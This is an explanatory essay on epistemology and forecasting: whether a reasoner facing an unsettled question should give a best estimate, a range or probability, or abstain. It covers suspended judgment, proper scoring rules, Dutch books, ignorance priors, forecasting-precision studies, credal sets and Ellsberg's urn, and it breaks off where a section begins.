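# When to Give a Best Estimate, Report Uncertainty or Abstain

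## What can a reasoner do when it cannot settle a question?

A doctor waiting for a test result, a weather forecaster and a language model (an AI system that produces text) all face questions they cannot settle with the evidence they have. Each can give a best estimate, meaning the single value or probability that the evidence best supports, if there is one. Each can also give a range, ask for more time or decline to answer. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have studied when each response is right, though they often use the same words for different things.

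Much of the disagreement appears in "I don't know", an edited instant-message conversation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published in 2006. His partner, identified only as X, held that saying "I don't know" is sometimes better than giving a best guess, especially to people who will take the guess at face value. X asked how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had seen, and Yudkowsky answered "10 to 1000".

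Yudkowsky wrote that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think", because even a person who has never seen the tree knows something about trees and apples. He would risk one dollar to win a million on the tree having fewer than 20 apples, and he concluded that he already gave that outcome a significant probability, whether he admitted it or not. Taking the bet shows only that his probability is above about one in a million. The LessWrong page *I don't know* states the general claim behind his argument as "refusing to choose is itself a choice".

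Yudkowsky conceded much more about speaking. He said that words mean whatever the listener takes them to mean, so "10 to 1000" is misleading if it makes someone believe the speaker has looked at the tree. X then gave the example of an employee whose boss acts on the employee's guess, loses money and blames the employee. Yudkowsky agreed that saying "I don't know" is a good way to stay out of trouble, but pointed out that this reason has nothing to do with evidence. The boss still has to act, and will now do so without whatever the employee knew.

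One commenter on the LessWrong rerun noticed that the range "10 to 1000" leaves out zero, a fairly likely number of apples for an unseen tree, though Yudkowsky had assumed an apple tree in bloom. This small correction shows that a range can be wrong too. A range with no stated confidence is also hard to judge, because readers can't tell whether it was meant as nearly certain or just probable.

X and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions: what the evidence supports, what the reasoner has worked out from it so far, and what the reasoner should say. All three came up when X asked for the name of a man outside. Yudkowsky replied that he could build a statistical model of the letter sequences in English names, "but that would be a lot of work". His knowledge therefore supported sharper probabilities than any he had computed. He was content to say "I don't know" aloud, because X knew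 as much about names as he did and would learn nothing from his guess.

It helps to keep these questions apart because people can give the same answer to any of them. Someone asked whether 8,051 is a prime number will probably say "I don't know", just as they would about the apples. But anyone who can divide can settle the question with a few more minutes of thought (8,051 is 83 times 97), whereas learning about the apples requires going outside to look at the tree.

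The possible responses differ in what they tell a listener:

| Response | For the apple tree | What the listener learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate | "About 200" | A central value, with no sign of how far off it may be |
| Probability | "70% that there are more than 100" | How confident the speaker is in one definite claim |
| Range | "10 to 1000" | Rough limits, whose firmness is unclear unless a probability comes with them |
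| "Not yet" | "Let me work it out" | That the speaker has not finished, and a better answer may come |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Very little, without knowing why the speaker chose it |
| Silence | Nothing | Whatever the listener reads into it |

"I don't know" is the most ambiguous of these. One commenter on the rerun took it to mean "I probably have no more information than you do", which is useful to tell someone. Another, a parent, often used it to mean "not yet", when they could not answer a question properly in the fifteen seconds before the next one. A reader of the original exchange described a box that he was 95% sure weighed between 10 and 50 pounds. He would say "I don't know" if asked its weight, because the range is too wide to be useful. But if told that the courier's limit was 70 pounds, he would answer at once that the box was very probably under it, even though his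 beliefs about its weight had not changed.

### Suspending, abstaining and withholding

Suspending judgment means being in a neutral state of mind about a question. Abstaining means giving no answer to the question, whatever one's state of mind. Withholding means having an estimate and choosing not to state it. A student who suspends judgment on an exam question may still tick a box if wrong answers carry no penalty, and so does not abstain. X's employee is withholding if he thinks the boss's plan will probably fail but says "I don't know".

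Suspending judgment takes more than having no opinion. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, pointed out that hardly any of her readers had ever believed or disbelieved that Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967. They had not suspended judgment about it either, because the question had never come up. Having thought about the question is not enough either. Someone two minutes into a five-minute deliberation has no belief yet, but has not suspended judgment because they are still thinking.

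Friedman's best case has two readers, A and B, who consider whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. A sees that he has no relevant evidence and suspends judgment. B knows a little about Friedman and starts searching his memory for anything that might help, but a plumber arrives and he drops the matter. Neither man now has a belief about the jury. Friedman says that A is agnostic while B has merely stopped thinking about the question, and she concludes that suspending judgment is, or at least involves, an attitude of its own. She adds that Quebec did not allow women on juries in 1970, so a reader who knew that law and knew where her mother was living could have ruled the story out. B may have been close to answering "no" when he stopped. If asked at that moment, both men might say "I don't know", but only A would be reporting the conclusion he had reached.

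A person can also suspend judgment without thinking the two answers equally likely. Friedman allows that they may favour one answer without having decided that it is true. For example, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can be undecided about whether it will rain.

Other writers draw these distinctions differently, and their conflicting terms cause confusion. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, uses "suspend" in its everyday sense of putting something off. Suppose a patient who has had several suspicious skin spots that proved harmless now has new ones, and a definitive test will come back in a few days. Or suppose a tired person at midnight has until tomorrow evening to choose between two insurance plans. Both have good reason to put off judging, which McGrath calls suspending judgment. He uses "refraining" for deliberately making no judgment, whether or not the person plans to return to the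 question. He reserves "agnosticism" for the neutral attitude itself.

McGrath's division is useful because it separates reasons to wait from evidence about the answer. If a test result is due on Thursday, the patient has an excellent reason to wait until then, but the pending result doesn't change how strongly today's evidence suggests that the spots are harmless. So the patient can properly say "not yet" about a final verdict and still, if pressed, say "probably harmless". McGrath's "suspension" is close to the "not yet" in the table, while his "agnosticism" is nearer to suspending judgment as a state of mind.

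"Withholding" also has a second use. Friedman, in a later debate with McGrath, gives "withholding belief" as another name for suspending judgment, so in philosophy the word often describes someone who has not formed a belief, while in ordinary speech it describes someone who has one and keeps it back. Computer scientists use "abstention" more broadly too. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as refusing to answer but treats it as a matter of degree, from 0 (the model gives its answer) to 1 (it fully abstains). The survey counts expressing uncertainty as a form of abstention, although on the narrower meaning someone who says "70%" has answered. Its definition also covers a model that refuses because its answer could do harm, which may be a case of withholding but has little in common with not knowing.

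### Scoring a stated probability

A reasoner that cannot settle a question can still state a credence, its degree of confidence in a claim, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky warns against treating this number as a gauge of how sure one feels. Saying "98%" should mean that one expects to be wrong about twice on a hundred separate questions of the same difficulty, so others can judge a reasoner's probabilities by how often it is wrong.

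Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. A person who says "90%" but is right seven times in ten is overconfident. Someone who says "98%" a thousand times and is wrong only five times is underconfident, and should have been saying "99.5%".

No single outcome can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, but a scoring rule can mark each forecast in a way that rewards honesty. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted such a rule for the US Weather Bureau, whose forecasters could "play the system" by predicting something other than what they expected if they knew how the Bureau would mark them. He proposed penalising the squared error of the stated probability. In the modern version, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if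 it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, averaged over all the forecasts, so a lower score is better.

Take a reasoner whose credence in rain is 0.7. If it states 0.7, it expects a gap of 0.3 with probability 0.7 and a gap of 0.7 with probability 0.3:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in rain says "it will rain", which amounts to stating 1.0, it has a 0.3 chance of receiving the full penalty of 1 and otherwise receives none, so its expected penalty is 0.30. Stating 0.5 would bring a penalty of 0.25. At this credence, feigning ignorance therefore has a lower expected penalty than feigning certainty, and stating 0.7 has the lowest of the three.

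This holds for any credence. If the reasoner has credence p and states x, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term comes from the reasoner's uncertainty and doesn't depend on x. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when x equals p.

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. Williams and Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and Calibration*, describe the strict version as one where each probability has the highest expected accuracy when that expectation is calculated using the probability itself.

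Plausible rules often fail this test. Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red 60% of the time, blue 20% and green 20%. Before each flash, players divide a dollar of play money among the colours, and they win real money equal to their bet on the colour that flashes. Betting 60, 20 and 20 cents to match these frequencies earns an average of 44 cents a round. Betting the whole dollar on red earns an average of 60 cents, so a player who cares about money will claim to be certain of red.

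Yudkowsky prefers a different proper rule, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under this rule, the total score does not depend on how the predictions are divided. Someone who gives 60% to green on one flash and then 25% to blue on the next gets the same total as someone who gave 15% to the pair in advance. Both rules favour honest reports, but the logarithmic rule punishes false certainty much more harshly. The penalty for being wrong after stating 1.0 is 1 on the Brier score and infinite on the logarithmic score.

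Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster worth listening to. Yudkowsky points out that anyone can achieve it on yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each answer and attaching 50% confidence. About half the answers will be right, matching the stated confidence, but they will provide no information. The Brier score for this is a penalty of exactly 0.25 on every question. Someone who attaches 90% confidence to each of ten answers and gets two wrong is overconfident, yet their average penalty is 0.17. Stating 80% throughout, which would have matched their accuracy, would have lowered it only to 0.16. Their advantage over the coin-flipper comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell true answers from false ones, and their overconfidence reduces it only slightly.

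Brier had seen the same thing in weather forecasts, and concluded that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have matched the frequency perfectly but scored 0.42, worse than the 0.19 for the forecasts actually made. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones.) Forecasts are generally most useful when they are near 0 or 1, provided that the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

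Rewarding calibration alone can discourage honesty. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) addresses the problem that under earlier calibration measures, reporting the true probabilities does not always give the best result. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by giving a reasoner with a credence of 0.7 a reason to report 0.7, but it doesn't help a reasoner that has no such number to report.

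## Why think that a reasoner always has a best estimate?

The precise view holds that a rational reasoner has one exact credence in every claim it considers. If this is right, there is always a number to report, even about the apples on an unseen tree. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) illustrates a difficulty with the claim that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to say why anyone's credence in this claim should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. Defenders of the precise view can grant that nobody can explain this. They treat exact credences as an ideal that people miss only because they cannot compute enough or introspect accurately enough.

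The simplest argument for the view starts from the fact that people have to act. Someone leaving the house either takes an umbrella or doesn't. Suppose carrying it is as bad as losing $1, and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5. Taking the umbrella then makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least 20%, so someone who leaves it at home is acting as if the chance is no higher than that.

One choice shows only whether the person's credence is above or below 20%. If the nuisance were as bad as losing $2, the dividing line would be 40%. Enough choices with the nuisance set at different values would narrow the credence to a small range, provided the person switches at a single point. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded this approach to probability in the 1920s and 1930s, used bets for the same purpose. De Finetti identified a person's credence in rain with the price at which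 they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Betting prices can conflict. Suppose that in the morning someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, and that in the evening, having learned nothing new, they put the chance of a dry day tomorrow at 60%. If they act on both credences, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't.

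| Tomorrow | Paid for both tickets | Rain ticket pays | Dry ticket pays | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0 | Loses $0.20 |
| Dry | $1.20 | $0 | $1.00 | Loses $0.20 |

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If the two credences were both 40%, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the person for 80 cents and collect a dollar the next day.

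The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that if someone's prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The rules are that no credence is below 0 or above 1, that a claim certain to be true gets 1, and that the credence in "one or the other" of two incompatible claims is the sum of the credences in each. This result leaves open whether prices that obey the rules could also lead to a guaranteed loss. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss.

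An obvious reply is that nobody has to bet with bookmakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry agrees, and adds that a person with incoherent prices could even be guaranteed a profit if the bookmaker took the wrong side of the bets. In the related *money pump* argument, someone with circular preferences pays for one swap after another. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects both kinds of argument, on the grounds that a state of mind shouldn't be condemned for the choices it leads to.

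But Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and this reading is harder to dismiss. The two weather tickets are together worth exactly a dollar, whatever the weather, but the person values them at $1.20. That is a mistake even if no bookmaker exploits it.

The same mistake also makes credences less accurate. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day receive penalties of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whichever happens. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would receive a total of 0.50, so the person could have done better without knowing anything more about the weather.

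These arguments show that a reasoner's exact credences should fit together if it has any, but not that it must have them. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay critical of the precise view, makes this objection to a related result, Cox's theorem. The theorem proves that any measure of belief meeting three conditions is equivalent to a probability. The first condition is that every belief gets a single real number, and a critic who rejects it can accept the proof without having an exact credence in anything. The equivalent assumption in the Dutch book argument is that a person will take either side of a bet at one price.

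### Buying at 8 and selling at 44

A market trader who read Yudkowsky's exchange about the apple tree objected to this assumption. Traders usually quote one price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell. For claims that pay 100 if true, the trader might buy "Hillary Clinton elected president in 2008" at 23 and sell it at 29, but buy "a person recovers from cryonic suspension by 2040" at 8 and sell it at 44. Others can see from the wider gap that the trader is much less sure of the right odds for cryonics.

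No bookmaker can turn this gap into a Dutch book. Selling the cryonics claim at 44 is equivalent to buying its opposite at 56, so the trader will pay at most 8 + 56 = 64 for the two opposite claims, which together always pay 100. The trader will sell the same pair for no less than 44 + 92 = 136. Someone with a credence of 25% would expect to profit from both buying at 8 and selling at 44, and bets that all have a positive expected profit under the same probabilities can't add up to a certain loss. The Dutch book argument rules out the reverse, buying at 44 and selling at 8, because the trader would lose 36 on every round trip.

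A defender of the precise view will reply that the trader should trade inside the gap. If the claim is priced at 25, the trader should buy if they think it more than 25% likely and sell if they think it less likely. To have no reason to trade at any price between 8 and 44, their credence would have to move with the market price. Standing aside therefore gives up an expected profit. But this reply assumes that the trader has a credence to compare with 25, which is what the two sides disagree about.

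The precise view can also explain the gap, because an offer to trade is evidence. Suppose a trader has a credence of exactly 21% in some claim and thinks that half the people in the market already know the answer and trade on it, while the other half buy or sell at random. The next person will then want to buy 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. An offer to buy therefore triples the odds that the claim is true, from 21:79 to 63:79, or 44%. An offer to sell cuts the odds to a third, 7:79, or 8%. So this trader, with one exact credence, would buy at 8 and sell at 44.

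That explanation fits a claim about next week's company results better than one about cryonics in 2040, because nobody can already know how cryonics will turn out. On the cryonics claim, the trader may leave a wide gap because they dislike risk, or because they don't want to tie up money for decades to earn a small expected profit. Either way, a wide gap doesn't prove that the trader lacks an exact credence.

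The defender can also take away the option of standing aside. A trader who must either buy or sell at every price will switch from one to the other at some price. Critics answer that being forced to choose doesn't turn indecision into indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who says that an indifferent person has determined that two options are equally good, while an undecided person has not.

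A small bonus can distinguish indifference from having no estimate. Suppose the trader has no preference between buying and selling at 25, and someone adds a cent to the payment for selling. A trader who was exactly indifferent will now prefer to sell, but one who had no idea what the odds were could still be undecided. Forcing a choice always produces an action, but the trader may have picked it by habit or by flipping a coin.

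### Finding a number without evidence

Even a reasoner with exact and coherent credences may not have a *best* estimate. Someone who is 1% confident of rain and 99% confident of a dry day is safe from Dutch books, and so is someone with the reverse credences. Some defenders of the precise view accept this and allow people with the same evidence to start from different credences. A defender who says that the evidence supports one number needs a rule for choosing it, including when there is no evidence.

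X raised this case by asking Yudkowsky about something only an alien would know. Yudkowsky said he would use an ignorance prior, a starting set of probabilities for someone who knows nothing relevant. His would spread probability evenly over all the possibilities, so any particular name for an alien would get only a tiny share. This follows the principle of indifference, under which a reasoner with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal credence. For example, it should give each face of an unfamiliar six-sided die a credence of 1/6.

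The principle of maximum entropy extends this to cases where the reasoner knows a little. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The reasoner then chooses the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows. If it knows only that a die has six faces, it again assigns 1/6 to each. If it also knows that the die's long-run average is 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six. Any other probabilities with the same average would be less spread out, and so would build in information that the reasoner doesn't have.

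However, these rules depend on how one describes the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a marble might give "red" a credence of 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "yellow". For a continuous quantity, there may be no obvious list of options to start from.

Suppose a driver covered 60 miles in between one and three hours, and we know nothing else about the trip. If we spread probability evenly over the time, the probability that the trip took less than two hours is 1/2. But the average speed was between 20 and 60 miles an hour, and the trip took less than two hours if that speed was above 30. If we spread probability evenly over the speed, the probability of that is 30/40, or 3/4. The answers differ because speed is 60 divided by time, and a spread that is even over a quantity is never even over its reciprocal. Maximum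 entropy has the same problem, because it gives an even spread over whichever quantity we apply it to.

One way out is to look for a prior that gives the same answer under both descriptions. Spreading the probability evenly over the *logarithm* of the time does this here, since the probability of a trip of less than two hours is then 63% whether one starts from time or speed. But that choice needs a justification too. If the length of the trip is uncertain only because nobody noticed when the driver left between nine and eleven, an even spread over the time seems more natural. Knowing how the uncertainty arose can therefore help to choose the prior, but that knowledge is itself evidence. A reasoner without it has several reasonable-looking rules and no neutral way of choosing between them, so the precise view is weakest when the reasoner has the least evidence.

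### When two credences of 0.5 differ

Critics of the precise view also object that a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Philosophers distinguish the *weight* of evidence, which is how much there is, from its *balance*, which is the direction it points. A reasoner can have a credence of 0.5 because it has plenty of evidence that is evenly balanced or because it has none. On the precise view, these two credences differ in resilience, meaning how little a credence changes when new evidence arrives.

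Suppose one bent coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has never been tossed. Suppose also that, for each coin, the reasoner began by treating every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, as equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, its credence in heads on the next toss is then (h + 1)/(n + 2).

| Credence in heads | Coin tossed 100 times | Coin never tossed |
| --- | --- | --- |
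| Now | 51/102 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| After one more head | 52/103 = 0.505 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| After ten more heads in a row | 61/112 = 0.54 | 11/12 = 0.92 |

If the reasoner had to bet on the next toss, it should accept the same odds for both coins. The difference between the coins matters when the reasoner can learn more before betting. Suppose it wins $1 for calling the toss correctly, and can pay to see a practice toss before calling. For the untossed coin, the practice toss raises the reasoner's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, so seeing that toss is worth about 17 cents. For the other coin, it is worth half a cent.

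Yudkowsky gave much the same answer to a reader who wondered whether a 1-in-6 chance of ancient life on Mars was the same kind of thing as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a six. He agreed that stating only the betting odds leaves out information, such as how easily further evidence would change them, but held that someone who really thinks both chances are 1 in 6 should bet at the same odds on both. Experiments with Ellsberg's urn have found that many people instead prefer to bet where they know the probabilities.

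Reporting a credence's resilience is better than reporting a vaguer number. A listener learns more from "50%, but ten tosses could take me above 90%" than from "about even", and the estimate stays precise. But resilience also depends on the ignorance prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for coins, puts more weight on strong biases. Under that prior, one head moves the credence for the untossed coin to 3/4 instead of 2/3, while the credence for the coin with 100 tosses still moves to 0.505. So a reasoner with a precise credence can report how shaky it is, but two reasonable priors will differ most on this when there is least evidence.

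### Do the finer numbers carry information?

A more practical objection is that exact probabilities for complicated matters are mostly noise. John Maynard Keynes wrote of some such matters in 1937, "We simply do not know." Many foreign policy analysts take a similar view and avoid numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

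In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether forecasters lose anything by using broad categories instead of numbers. (This is Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, not the philosopher who wrote on suspended judgment.) They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasts came from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015 and sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour of training in probability. Each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters".

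The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins correspond roughly to saying "we judge that it will" or "we judge that it won't", and three to low, medium and high confidence. They also tried the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts were supposed to use, from "remote" to "almost certain", which are narrower at the ends of the scale. These are the median increases in the Brier penalty:

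| Forecasters | Official seven categories | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that broad categories discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters".

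The average losses are larger than the medians. Superforecasters' scores got 562% worse on average with two bins and 40% worse with seven equal bins. Much of the size of these figures comes from measuring the loss as a percentage of a very small penalty. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Moving the forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, about 7%, makes the penalty nearly 13 times as large, but still only 0.005. The difference between 2% and 7% can still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

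The losses were also concentrated near certainty. With seven equal bins, superforecasters' median loss was 32% for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins and only 1% for forecasts near even odds. Across all forecasters, however, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score, probably because many of these forecasts were overconfident.

Rounding can increase a forecaster's Brier penalty even when it leaves them perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone gives 10% to a hundred events, of which 10 happen, and 30% to another hundred, of which 30 happen. Their average penalty is 0.15. If they had said 20% every time, they would still have been calibrated, since 40 of the 200 events happened, but their penalty would have been 0.16. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) splits the Brier score into unavoidable uncertainty, reliability (calibration within each bin) and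 resolution, which can improve when a forecaster divides events into finer bins. The penalty rises in this example because merging the two groups reduces resolution by 0.01.

Not every digit of an estimate is informative, however. Friedman and colleagues estimated the smallest number of equal bins into which forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. Using a statistical model, they estimated fewer than four for an ordinary forecaster with an average score. These figures probably understate how much information the forecasts carried, since a small loss is hard to detect when someone has made few forecasts. The hour of training raised the number by about two-thirds of a bin, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

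The study has limits as evidence for the precise view. The researchers rounded numerical forecasts after collecting them instead of asking some forecasters to use words from the start, so they did not directly compare forecasting in numbers with forecasting in words. They also measured accuracy across hundreds of questions, and finer numbers could be more accurate overall even if the evidence on any one question supported only a range of several percentage points. Forecasters made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. A superforecaster's 12% on an election next month may well be more informative than "unlikely", but these results cannot show whether the same is true of a 0.75 probability of four degrees of warming by 2080.

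## Why think that evidence sometimes supports no single estimate?

On the imprecise view, evidence sometimes supports a set of credences but no particular one in the set. Keynes argued for a similar view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He thought that people can compare two probabilities numerically only in special cases. In other cases they can tell which is greater but not by how much, and some pairs cannot be compared at all.

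Isaac Levi, a philosopher who developed a detailed version of the view from the 1970s onwards, was interested in people who know their own minds perfectly well but still decline to give a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him as saying that such a person may do so out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. Levi distinguished this from the more ordinary problem of having an exact credence but being unable to find out what it is, just as a person might not know their own blood pressure.

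Mark Kaplan went further, holding that the precise view sets the wrong ideal because anyone with an exact credence in every claim is "not giving evidence its due". Peter Walley, a statistician who worked out much of the mathematics in a 1991 book, wrote that when we have little or no information, we can't expect even clever reasoning to reveal a most probable hypothesis. The philosopher James Joyce holds that credences should be no sharper than the evidence requires. Anna Mahtani explains in her survey *Imprecise Probabilities* that this makes Joyce stricter than some of his allies. He thinks it is irrational to have a credence of exactly 0.35 that snow will fall in London on a New Year's Day years from now, while they think an exact credence is allowed but not required.

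### Credal sets

Philosophers represent an imprecise state of belief by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. Each function gives an exact credence to every claim and obeys the rules of probability. The set is like a committee in which each function is a member, and the person's views are those that all the members share. If every member thinks snow is more likely on New Year's Day than on Midsummer's Day, so does the person. If the members disagree about how likely snow is, the person has no exact credence in it.

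The lower probability of a claim is the lower limit of the members' credences in it, and the upper probability is the upper limit, though no member need have a credence exactly at either limit. The upper probability of a claim is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. For example, if the credences in rain run from 0.2 to 0.4, those in a dry day run from 0.6 to 0.8.

Given new evidence E, each member updates separately by the usual rule, p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E), and any member that assigned E zero probability drops out. Suppose the barometer falls, and a fall is twice as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't. The member at 0.2 had odds of 1:4 on rain, which become 2:4, a probability of 0.33. The member at 0.4 had odds of 2:3, which become 4:3, a probability of 0.57. The range therefore moves from 0.2–0.4 to 0.33–0.57.

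A credal set contains more information than the ranges of its credences. If someone knows nothing about a coin, their credences in heads and in tails might both range from 0 to 1, but within each member of the set the two credences still add up to 1. Each member also assigns one head at least as high a credence as two heads in a row.

On the precise view, someone may have a credence of 0.5 in heads both for a coin of unknown bias and for a coin they know to be fair, and the two credences differ only in resilience. On the imprecise view, the credences themselves differ, because the credal set contains only 0.5 for the fair coin, written {0.5}, and everything from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin, written [0, 1].

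The chance grounding thesis, which the philosopher Roger White stated but did not endorse, requires a person's credences to cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Under this thesis, someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8 should have credences in heads that span that whole range. Joyce requires this only when the range is all that the person knows. If they also know that the coin came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a partner equally biased towards tails, he allows a credence of exactly 0.5.

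A range can be wide because evidence conflicts as well as because evidence is scarce, so its width does not reliably measure the weight of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, a person may have a good deal of evidence and still have a wide range. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave a similar example in 1982 with three tennis matches. A spectator knows that the players in the first match are equally good, has never heard of the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is far better but not which. The spectator could have a credence of 0.5 that a given player will win in each match, and a range might not distinguish the second match from the third. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore added a rating of how reliable each probability is. The rating peaks sharply at 0.5 for the first match, is spread out for the second, and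 is highest near 0 and 1 for the third.

Some philosophers also identify suspending judgment with having a credence of [0, 1]. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, del Rio (2022) objects that this rules out comparisons that people can plainly make. For example, someone may suspend judgment on whether Friedman's mother was a juror and still be more confident that a particular ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose. If their credence about the juror is [0, 1], some of the probability functions that represent their beliefs assign probability 1 to her having been one. They then don't count as more confident about the raffle, because that would require every function to give the raffle claim the higher probability.

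### A stranger's bag

A coin has two sides, which suggests 0.5 as a starting point. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a case that suggests no such starting point, although he goes on to argue against the imprecise view. A stranger approaches you on the street and pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-size tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be another tube of toothpaste?

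The principle of maximum entropy gives different answers depending on how one describes what might be in the bag. Carr (2019) maintains that an exact credence is always rationally permissible, even here. But being permitted to have an exact credence doesn't give one a reason to choose 0.4 over 0.5, and the lack of such a reason makes the example persuasive.

Suppose someone's credences in toothpaste run from 0.1 to 0.8. A ticket that pays $10 for toothpaste is then worth between $1 and $8 to them, while a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $5. They have no preference between the tickets. If the toothpaste prize goes up by ten cents, that ticket is worth between $1.01 and $8.08, and they still have no preference. Someone whose credence was exactly 0.5 would have been indifferent between the original tickets, but would prefer the toothpaste ticket after the increase.

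### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make and that no exact credences can explain. In one version, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

| Bet | Chance of winning, as far as you know |
| --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 |
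| Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose a bet on "red" over a bet on "blue", and many of them also choose a bet on "blue or yellow" over a bet on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know.

Suppose someone has exact credences r, b and y in drawing red, blue and yellow, and chooses bets by their chance of winning. Preferring "red" to "blue" then means that r is greater than b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. These conditions contradict each other, so no exact credences fit both preferences.

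No exact credences would fit these people's choices, even credences they have without knowing what they are. A credal set does fit if they judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. "Red" then beats "blue" by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3.

How much this supports the imprecise view depends on whether the choices are reasonable, which experiments alone can't show. Some experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities suggest that the pattern may be less common than people once thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people choose this way out of a habit from ordinary life, where anyone offering a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them. A person with exact credences who suspected rigging could make the same choices.

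### Choosing with a credal set

Someone with exact credences can choose the action with the highest expected value. If they have a credal set instead, an action may have a different expected value under each probability function in the set, so they need another rule for choosing.

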